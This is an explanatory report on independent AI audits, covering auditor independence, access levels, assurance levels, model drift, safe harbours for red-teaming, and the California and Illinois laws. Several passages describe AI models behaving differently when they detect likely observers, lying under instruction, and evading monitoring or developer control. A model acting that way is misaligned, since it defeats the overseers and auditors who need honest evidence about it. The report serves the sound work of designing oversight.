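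Finally, the fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished offenders, and there may be no such regulator to act on an AI audit. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Other business, long service and supervision

The evidence on the remaining choices is more scattered. Raji and colleagues collected studies from finance, food safety, car testing and other fields to help design AI audits.

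In the best-known case of an auditor with other business, Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and many people partly blame Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client. One study found that emissions-testing garages with more chances to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But another study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. Still, a firm that designed the résumé vendor's bias test should clearly not audit that test.

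An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. This suggests that companies should change auditors regularly, but studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results, partly because a new auditor knows less about the company. As a compromise, US law on financial audits requires a change of lead partner but lets the firm stay. In an AI audit, a new person could likewise sign the findings while some of the old team stay on to explain how the data fit together.

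Auditors also need supervision. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Research suggests that its inspections improved audits, partly because weaker firms left the market. Even honest auditors can be inconsistent. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

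It is less clear whether governments should license auditors. Raji and colleagues cite studies of accountants, dentists and teachers, most of which found that stricter licensing did not improve the work. Stricter licensing also tends to reduce the number of people available to do it. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body. NTIA, the US agency for which Goodman wrote her report, quotes a call for both licensing and independent inspection of auditors' work.

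### A design for outside oversight

From this evidence Raji and colleagues develop a design with five parts:

- **Targets and scope.** A national system for reporting incidents would show auditors where to look, and each audit would ask a precise question.
- **Independence.** A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.
- **Access.** Auditors would have a right to the data and systems they need.
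- **Professional standards.** A board modelled on the PCAOB would set rules, vet auditors and discipline those who break them.
- **Action afterwards.** Auditors would file their reports in a register, so that a company couldn't bury a bad one.

An independent auditor can't find much without access, and one with full access may not report what it finds if it isn't independent. Raji and colleagues say that when a company chooses and pays the auditor and sets its scope and access, and little is required after the audit, the audit may be no different from an internal one.

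They also warn against using environmental, social and governance (ESG) certificates as a model. ESG covers global warming, labour practices, executive pay, diversity and much else, so companies can be certified for whatever they already do, which makes the certificate "cheap talk". One study they cite found that some companies disclosed nothing about climate change, some used stock phrases, and others gave detailed figures for their emissions.

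"Responsible AI" is just as broad. If the résumé vendor hires an auditor to certify that it is responsible, even an independent auditor could honestly do so without calculating an impact ratio. Raji and colleagues recommend starting from existing law and asking, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased.

Most of their evidence comes from other industries and from the United States, and they call their survey selective. They also reviewed each part of the design separately, although the effect of one part may depend on the others.

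### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It builds on a general standard that bars certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know. National accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006.

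The standard should help a buyer rule out firms with no relevant expertise, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier, as in Gujarat's old system.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. One regulates who may carry out certain audits, and the other creates a state designation for auditors with proven expertise.

#### AB 1405: a register of auditors

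California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law, so a voluntary ethics audit could fall outside the rules.

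Registered auditors must follow several rules on conflicts of interest:

- They can't take an audit if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- They can't audit a system or process that they had a material part in designing, building or running.
- People working on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the audited company while the audit lasts.
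- A firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law lets them start the day after they finish, which makes it easier for a company to reward a friendly auditor.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. It may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, though the auditor may first fix the problem or contest the removal. Auditors may not punish employees who report them. Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the California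 Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

Registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. Auditors must describe their methods and list the standards they apply and any certifications they hold, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the state must say prominently that it doesn't endorse them. The law does require each audit team to collectively have the necessary skills.

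Companies can still choose and pay their auditors, and the law doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat an auditor's work, so enforcement will depend heavily on people reporting misconduct. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew the audits were unreliable, yet the system went on for years. The California agency can, however, adopt further standards on independence, which could fill some of these gaps.

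#### SB 813: state-designated verifiers

The second law concerns independent verification organisations, or IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines these as AI auditors that the agency designates because they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and when it can suspend or end a designation. It must consider their technical staff, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess.

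An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO still has an incentive to please a company that might hire it again, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, including on any changes in its funding that are relevant to its independence.

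No company has to hire an IVO, but early versions of the bill gave companies a strong reason to. If a certified system injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit under an approved standard relevant to such a case but not decisive. This protects injured people when a certificate was too lenient, but it also gives companies less reason to pay for a rigorous audit.

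### Too few auditors

Both laws assume that qualified auditors will be available. In December 2023 Semafor reported that only a handful of reputable AI audit firms existed, and a group of researchers and industry figures was setting up a professional association for auditors. Almost three years later Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people had the skills to staff IVOs for a strong scheme, such as one proposed in Massachusetts. Training them may take longer than many people expect. Illinois already requires audits of AI developers, and Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

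These reports should carry some weight, especially because Irwin found that even advocates of third-party auditing were raising the alarm. But they mainly concern the developers of the most advanced models, whose auditors may have to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The résumé tool is easier to audit because its auditor mostly needs statistics, employment law and a working knowledge of language models, which a small team could cover.

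A shortage of qualified auditors also makes independence harder. Many of the people who understand advanced models have presumably worked for the companies that build them. A strict rule against recent employees would exclude some of the best candidates, while a loose one would let people judge their former colleagues' work. Barring former staff only from auditing their own work, as California does for 12 months, seems a reasonable compromise.

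Until the register opens, a company or regulator that commissions an audit has to vet the auditor itself. It can ask who will do the work and what similar systems they have tested, and request a past report with an adverse finding. It should also ask what share of the auditor's income comes from the company being audited. Even a skilled firm will find it hard to fail the résumé vendor's tool if it earns half its income from that vendor.

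### Whom a private audit market serves

Supporters of a private market argue that governments lack the expertise to inspect AI themselves. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of recent hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them, and say that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification.

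Companies may shop around for the most lenient licensed auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This gives insurers a better incentive than a fee gives auditors, but only for harms that lead to successful claims. A job applicant who never learns why a hiring tool rejected her won't sue, so her rejection costs the insurer nothing.

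In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) study the audit provisions in two laws on online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. They are concerned about who will run the audit market, and warn that traditional audit firms may reduce ambitious research methods to standard procedures, or lose them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. This is more plausible in California, where the special treatment of accountants lets large accounting firms enter the market under rules they already know.

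Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed people who work on algorithmic audits and found that the practice remained poorly defined. Without agreed standards, they say, outsiders can't easily verify claims that a system has been audited, and such claims may even make harm worse. They want compulsory audits against clear standards, with a direct role for the people the systems are most likely to harm. Those people have no say in an ordinary audit contract, so the résumé vendor and its auditor can, for example, agree to leave out disability without asking any disabled applicants.

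Fully public inspection would avoid some of these conflicts, but Raji and colleagues think it unlikely in the near term because government agencies have too little capacity. The Gujarat trial suggests that private auditors can serve the public reasonably well if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays them. The auditors were private firms under both systems, and some of them reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had.

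## Getting the access and evidence an audit needs

Even an auditor that the company didn't choose or pay depends on the company for most of the evidence. To say who is responsible for a fault, the auditor has to find out what people knew and decided at each stage, as well as how the finished system behaves.

### What to ask for at each stage

For the résumé-screening tool, a full request might look like this.

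| Stage | What the auditor needs to see | Who probably holds it | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Specification, impact assessment, minutes of meetings | Vendor | Who decided which jobs the tool was fit for, and what harm they foresaw |
| Data | The past hiring records, their sources, contracts with suppliers | Vendor, data supplier | Whether the records favoured men, and who accepted them |
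| Training | Training logs, settings, earlier versions of the model | Vendor, model developer | Whether adapting the language model introduced the fault |
| Testing | All test results, including those of abandoned tests | Vendor, model developer | Who knew about the fault, and when |
| Release | Approvals, waivers, lists of known failures | Vendor | Who allowed the sale despite the results |
| Integration | Cut-off scores and a record of who changed them | Employer, vendor | Whether the employer's settings caused the fault |
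| Use and monitoring | Application logs, complaints, records of human review | Employer, vendor | Whether real applicants lost out, and whether anyone noticed |
| Retirement | Deletion records, archived models and logs | Vendor, employer | Whether anyone can still investigate old decisions |

A good audit trail would contain much of this. The auditor should still choose which releases and logs to examine, since a company that chooses them can leave out its worst ones.

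Auditors also need to learn things from people that documents leave out. The minutes of a meeting might show that the head of product approved version 4.2, but not why nobody there mentioned the failed bias test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that in his experience an auditor can get as little done with a million documents as with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

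### Why test results seldom show who caused a fault

In practice, outside auditors have often had to work from tests alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave an early statement of what this leaves out. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see the outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
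- With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can retrain it as an experiment.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees how people built and used the system, through data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

One bad output in a black-box test proves that a system has a fault, but these tests can't prove that it has none, since nobody can try every input. They also treat the system as a single object, so the auditor can't test a model separately from the filters around it.

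Suppose the auditor of the résumé tool knows only that it selected 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women. The language model might be biased, or the vendor might have adapted it using hiring records that favoured men. The software that reads uploaded files might mishandle career breaks, or the employer might have set an unsuitable cut-off score. Any of these problems could produce the same figures, but different companies would be responsible for them.

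More access lets the auditor rule out some of these explanations. If men and women have similar scores overall and the gap appears only at this employer's cut-off, the cut-off is the likely cause. Otherwise, the auditor can send identical CVs under men's and women's names to the original language model and then to the vendor's adapted version. A gap that appears only in the adapted version suggests that the vendor introduced it. This test would miss bias against CV details that correlate with sex, such as career breaks, so the auditor should vary those too.

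By now the auditor may know the stage, but not who was at fault or whether they knew. Finding that out requires outside-the-box evidence, such as the hiring records, the name of the person who approved them and the results of the vendor's own tests. Casper and colleagues say that such evidence lets auditors trace problems to datasets and to developers' decisions, and may deter developers from taking risks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, similarly wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

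Tests can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A model may also behave differently depending on the user. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effect was small on average, but Krywko reports that it is harder to detect in newer models because their written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

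White-box access helps auditors, but it doesn't make a model fully transparent. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are imperfect and hard to apply to large models. A dated email about a failed test would often be more useful for assigning responsibility than the model's weights.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels are for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

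| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some with safety filters off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in places the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
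| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the computing hardware, with inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

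The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, and want those with the most advanced systems to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level at which an auditor could say with much confidence whether people followed the company's release procedure.

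Practice was well short of this in December 2025. Most outside evaluators could only query a model, much as a customer can, and they assessed it once, although companies often changed their systems afterwards. Evaluators seldom examined how the company managed risk. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027.

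The contributors admit that these dates and costs are guesses, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from greater demand for audits. But the basic idea, that an audit report should state what the auditor took on trust, costs almost nothing to adopt.

Stating what the auditor checked and what it took on trust would be useful for smaller companies too. A vendor of résumé-screening software probably couldn't afford even AAL-1, but its auditor could still write, "We recalculated the impact ratio from the employer's logs, but relied on the vendor's statement that all customers use the same version." A customer with different settings would then know that the finding might not apply to its copy. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined but wrong about the company if the auditor saw only the best-behaved product.

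### How much access is enough?

Auditors usually ask for more access than companies want to give. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether auditors can make up for limited access with more data or more computing power.

They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor in three tasks: estimating the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, detecting a developer that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and telling whether a language model was lying. For each task, they varied how much of the model's interior the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the probe was, using size as a stand-in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

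In the table, the fairness figures are reductions in the estimate's average error, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The other figures are gains on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. "Layers" are the successive stages of calculation inside a model.

| Task | More data | More computing power | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 0.04–0.10, with a large enough probe | 0.02–0.10 | 0.01–0.03 |
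| Detecting substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | About 0.19 in total, from a starting point of 0.50 |
| Detecting lies | 0.17 without access to layers, 0.06 with it | 0.035 at most, with the most data | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further layer |

The fairness result makes sense because a gap in outputs can be measured from the outputs if there are enough of them. But a probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting substituted answers, however much data it had, because a substituted "yes" looks just like a real one.

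In lie detection, more data can partly make up for less access to a model's layers. Goyal and colleagues used probes to detect lies in transcripts from four language models. In some transcripts, the model had followed an instruction to deceive by giving a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one layer, they scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. A company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of access by revealing only one layer.

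But an auditor shouldn't rely on such a probe yet. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For some kinds of lie, more access or more data made the results worse, possibly because the probes had learned quirks of their training examples.

The other two tasks used small models with five inputs and invented data, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial systems. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues varied access only to the model, not to documents or records of decisions, so they tested how well an auditor can find a fault but not how well the auditor can trace it to a person.

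Their results suggest that an auditor who wants the résumé tool's impact ratio should press for complete application logs before asking to see inside the language model. If the auditor suspects that the vendor is supplying false scores, more of the same data won't help, and the auditor needs access to the model or a second set of records from the employer.

### When the model changes after the audit

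A provider can make a careful audit out of date without telling anyone. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether language models favoured start-up founders of a particular sex, origin or education. The models played an investor deciding whether to fund a start-up and how much to offer, and the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests to models from five developers.

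Only one of the four models in the 2025 audit was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. It was a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which in principle should not have changed. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount offered, and its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared.

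The evidence that this model changed is reasonably good but not conclusive. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years, but no single change passed the strictest test, which accounted for the small number of names. The 2025 responses also include no record of which model actually produced them.

Changes between a model and its successor could be much larger. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among the founders who got money, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

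All the models favoured elite universities in every round, so the bias persisted even after earlier measurements of it had gone out of date. Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and may be relevant to judging a founder. The experiment matters here because an audit of bias by race or sex could go out of date in the same way.

Providers promise little notice before they retire a model. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months for generally available models, but each gave three months for its model in the study. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one model to a newer one, and announced this in a list of changes on its website. None of the standard contracts that Facchini read guaranteed that a model would stay the same, although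 large customers may negotiate better terms.

#### Who should test again?

Facchini gives the job to the organisation that builds a purchased model into its own system (the vendor, in the résumé example). The vendor should use a fixed version where one exists, record which model answered each request, and test again whenever the developer announces a retirement or redirects requests. The developer should have to give notice of these changes and identify the exact version in every response. This matches the division of duties required for the responsibility matrix.

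Some changes have no announced date, so the vendor can't rely on announcements alone. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. The vendor could also run the same set of sample CVs every month and check whether the scores shift. The employer should recalculate pass rates among its own applicants, because they may not resemble the people in the sample CVs.

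A retest by the vendor is an internal check, so nobody should present the old finding as covering the new model until the outside auditor has reviewed the retest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. For the résumé tool, the auditor could write that the finding expires when the vendor changes the language model, retrains the tool or alters the default cut-off.

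### Why companies limit access, and what can be done

Companies have some good reasons for refusing access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues say thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Training data and application logs contain personal information. An auditor who works for several competitors might carry ideas from one to another. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used them to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

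Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than looking at its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

#### Supervised access

Most of the security problem comes from letting auditors take material away, which a company can avoid in several ways. It can let auditors run their own tests on a model's internals through an interface that never releases the weights. It can give them a mock model and mock data to develop a test on, then run the finished test on the real ones. Or it can bring them to a secure room at its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

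Companies already accept similar arrangements when they merge. A "clean team" studies each side's secrets but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. Contracts can also penalize auditors who leak.

An audit should protect the auditor's tests as well as the company's secrets, because a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

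#### Confidential reports and redaction

An auditor can see more than the public does. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and publishing only a summary. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

It is difficult to decide who may remove what from an auditor's published findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving a right to redact in the first proposal already gives up on safety. That seems too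 strong, since publishing a way round a model's safeguards could cause harm. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company would rather keep quiet, so someone outside the company should settle disputes over what counts as proprietary.

For now, auditors' access usually depends on developers' goodwill. In summer 2026, OpenAI voluntarily let two METR researchers and one from another group spend six days investigating a security incident, Platformer reported. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. That September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

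An auditor who is refused evidence can still hold the refusal against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors can. If the résumé vendor won't release its test results, the auditor would record that the vendor has not shown it met the criterion, rather than leave the criterion out of the report.

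### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers working without a contract have no guaranteed access to a system, and they may be penalized for testing it at all. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Other researchers feared lawsuits, so they delayed their work, shared results only with friends or chose less sensitive subjects.

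This account rests on the experience of Longpre and colleagues and on informal discussions with other researchers, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. Still, researchers have an incentive to avoid risking their accounts, because losing one may also leave them unable to do other work.

Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments by companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, they suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could decide who qualifies, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Some companies already run access programmes, but these let the company choose its critics,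 and applicants with contacts inside seem to do better.

Existing legal protection has a gap that affects fairness audits. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a lawyer said that such protections need to cover bias and other harmful outputs explicitly. A researcher who sends hundreds of invented CVs to a hiring tool to test for racial discrimination may therefore have less legal protection than one who looks for a way to break into it.

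A safe harbour also protects only what researchers can do from outside. They might show that the résumé tool marks down Black applicants, but they would have no right to see the training data or the minutes of the release meeting. They may also not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, said at the same workshop that this was unclear when a flaw in a model also affects every company that builds on it. The responsibility matrix could include a row, "Receive and pass on reports of faults", with the model developer accountable for warning its customers and the vendor for warning employers.

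## Reporting the findings and making someone act on them

Once the auditor has enough evidence, it can write its findings. Whether anyone acts on a finding depends a good deal on how the auditor words it, and even more on who receives it.

### From a failed criterion to a remedy

Suppose an outside auditor examines version 5 of the résumé-screening tool, which the vendor released in July 2026, and writes this the following January:

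> The contract requires a women's impact ratio of at least 0.80 over six months. We calculated 0.73 from the employer's logs for July to December, so the tool did not meet the criterion. The gap appears in the vendor's adapted model but not in the language model the vendor rents, so the fault arose at the training stage. The vendor's head of product approved the release and is accountable for the correction. The vendor will deliver a corrected version by 31 March. We will run the same applications through it by 30 April and report the new ratio to the employer. If the ratio is still below 0.80, the employer may withhold a quarter of the annual fee until the tool passes.

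The finding has seven sentences, and leaving out almost any of them would let the vendor avoid responsibility. Without a criterion, the auditor could only report concerns about fairness, and the vendor could reply that no screening tool is perfectly fair. If the auditor gave the ratio but not the stage, the employer might lower its cut-off score, which could bring the ratio above 0.80 at this employer but leave the fault in the model for every other customer.

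It is hard to notice when nobody is responsible for acting on a finding. The vendor accepts the finding, but the product team waits for the training team, which waits for someone to approve the cost of retraining. Even when someone is responsible, they can truthfully say for years that work is under way if nobody has set a deadline.

The re-test matters because corrections often fail or cause new faults. Retraining might raise the ratio only to 0.76, or it might close the gap between men and women but make the tool worse for applicants over 50. The auditor should repeat the tests that the old version passed as well as the one it failed. The auditor should also leave the design of the correction to the vendor's engineers, or it will be judging its own work.

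Without a penalty, doing nothing may cost the vendor almost nothing, so it has little financial reason to pay for retraining. In the Gujarat trial, most of the fall in pollution came from the plants with the most to fear from the regulator. Somebody also has to be willing to impose the penalty. An employer that likes how quickly the tool processes applications may never withhold the vendor's fee.

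Even this finding leaves two problems unsolved. The tool will keep rejecting applicants until the corrected version arrives, so the auditor should ask what happens in the meantime. For example, recruiters could read every application below the cut-off. The corrected version also won't help the women the tool wrongly rejected between July and December. The employer would have to reopen their applications, or a court would have to award them damages.

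### Illinois's SB 315

A customer with enough bargaining power can insist on a contract that covers every part of this chain, but laws tend to cover only some parts. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had wanted the same requirement in earlier California and New York laws, but neither law included it when enacted.

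The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The résumé vendor would be far too small to qualify, but the company that rents it the language model might well do so.

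The Act also covers a narrow range of harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring doesn't count, however many people it affects, so an auditor could approve a developer under this Act without calculating an impact ratio.

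The vendor may still benefit indirectly. In its client note *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the law firm Shumaker expects the Act to change vendor contracts and the checks buyers make. The vendor could, for instance, read the audit report before renting the developer's model.

#### What the auditor checks

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

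The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check either. Some law firms, including Cooley, describe the audit as covering the whole Act, but Wilson Sonsini's description of it as an audit of the framework requirements is closer to the text.

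Section 10 lists ten topics that the framework must address, such as how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic and what it does if they could. The section lets the developer set the thresholds, so the auditor spends much of its time checking whether the developer did what it promised.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, a phrase the Act doesn't define. If a developer promised 40 safety tests before a release and ran 39, auditors might reasonably disagree about whether that was substantial compliance, especially if the missing test concerned biological weapons. The report must also describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations the auditor has.

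The Act does more than most laws of its kind to name responsible people. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough power. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) takes this to mean that auditors will look for clear lines of accountability.

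#### What a failed audit triggers

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so the 30 days could start late. A bad report has no other automatic consequences. The developer has no deadline for correcting the fault and may keep its models on the market. Nobody has to test again until the next yearly audit, and even then the Act doesn't require the auditor to follow up on last year's findings.

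A developer can face a penalty for conduct that the auditor uncovers, but not for failing the audit. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the auditor finds that it released one without this test. Failing to follow its own framework is an offence under the Act. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious it was.

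These fines are small for such companies. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the best-known developers have many times that revenue. Bad publicity may well worry them more.

Some deviations may carry no penalty. For example, Section 10 requires a developer to review its framework every year, but the list of offences doesn't include missing a review. The Attorney General could probably punish the developer only if it had promised the review in its framework.

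Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and even the Attorney General may not see the whole report. The Act gives the office access to it "with redactions", but another provision exempts any unredacted copies the office holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected it to receive some. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and five years more. A court could presumably order the developer to produce the full report.

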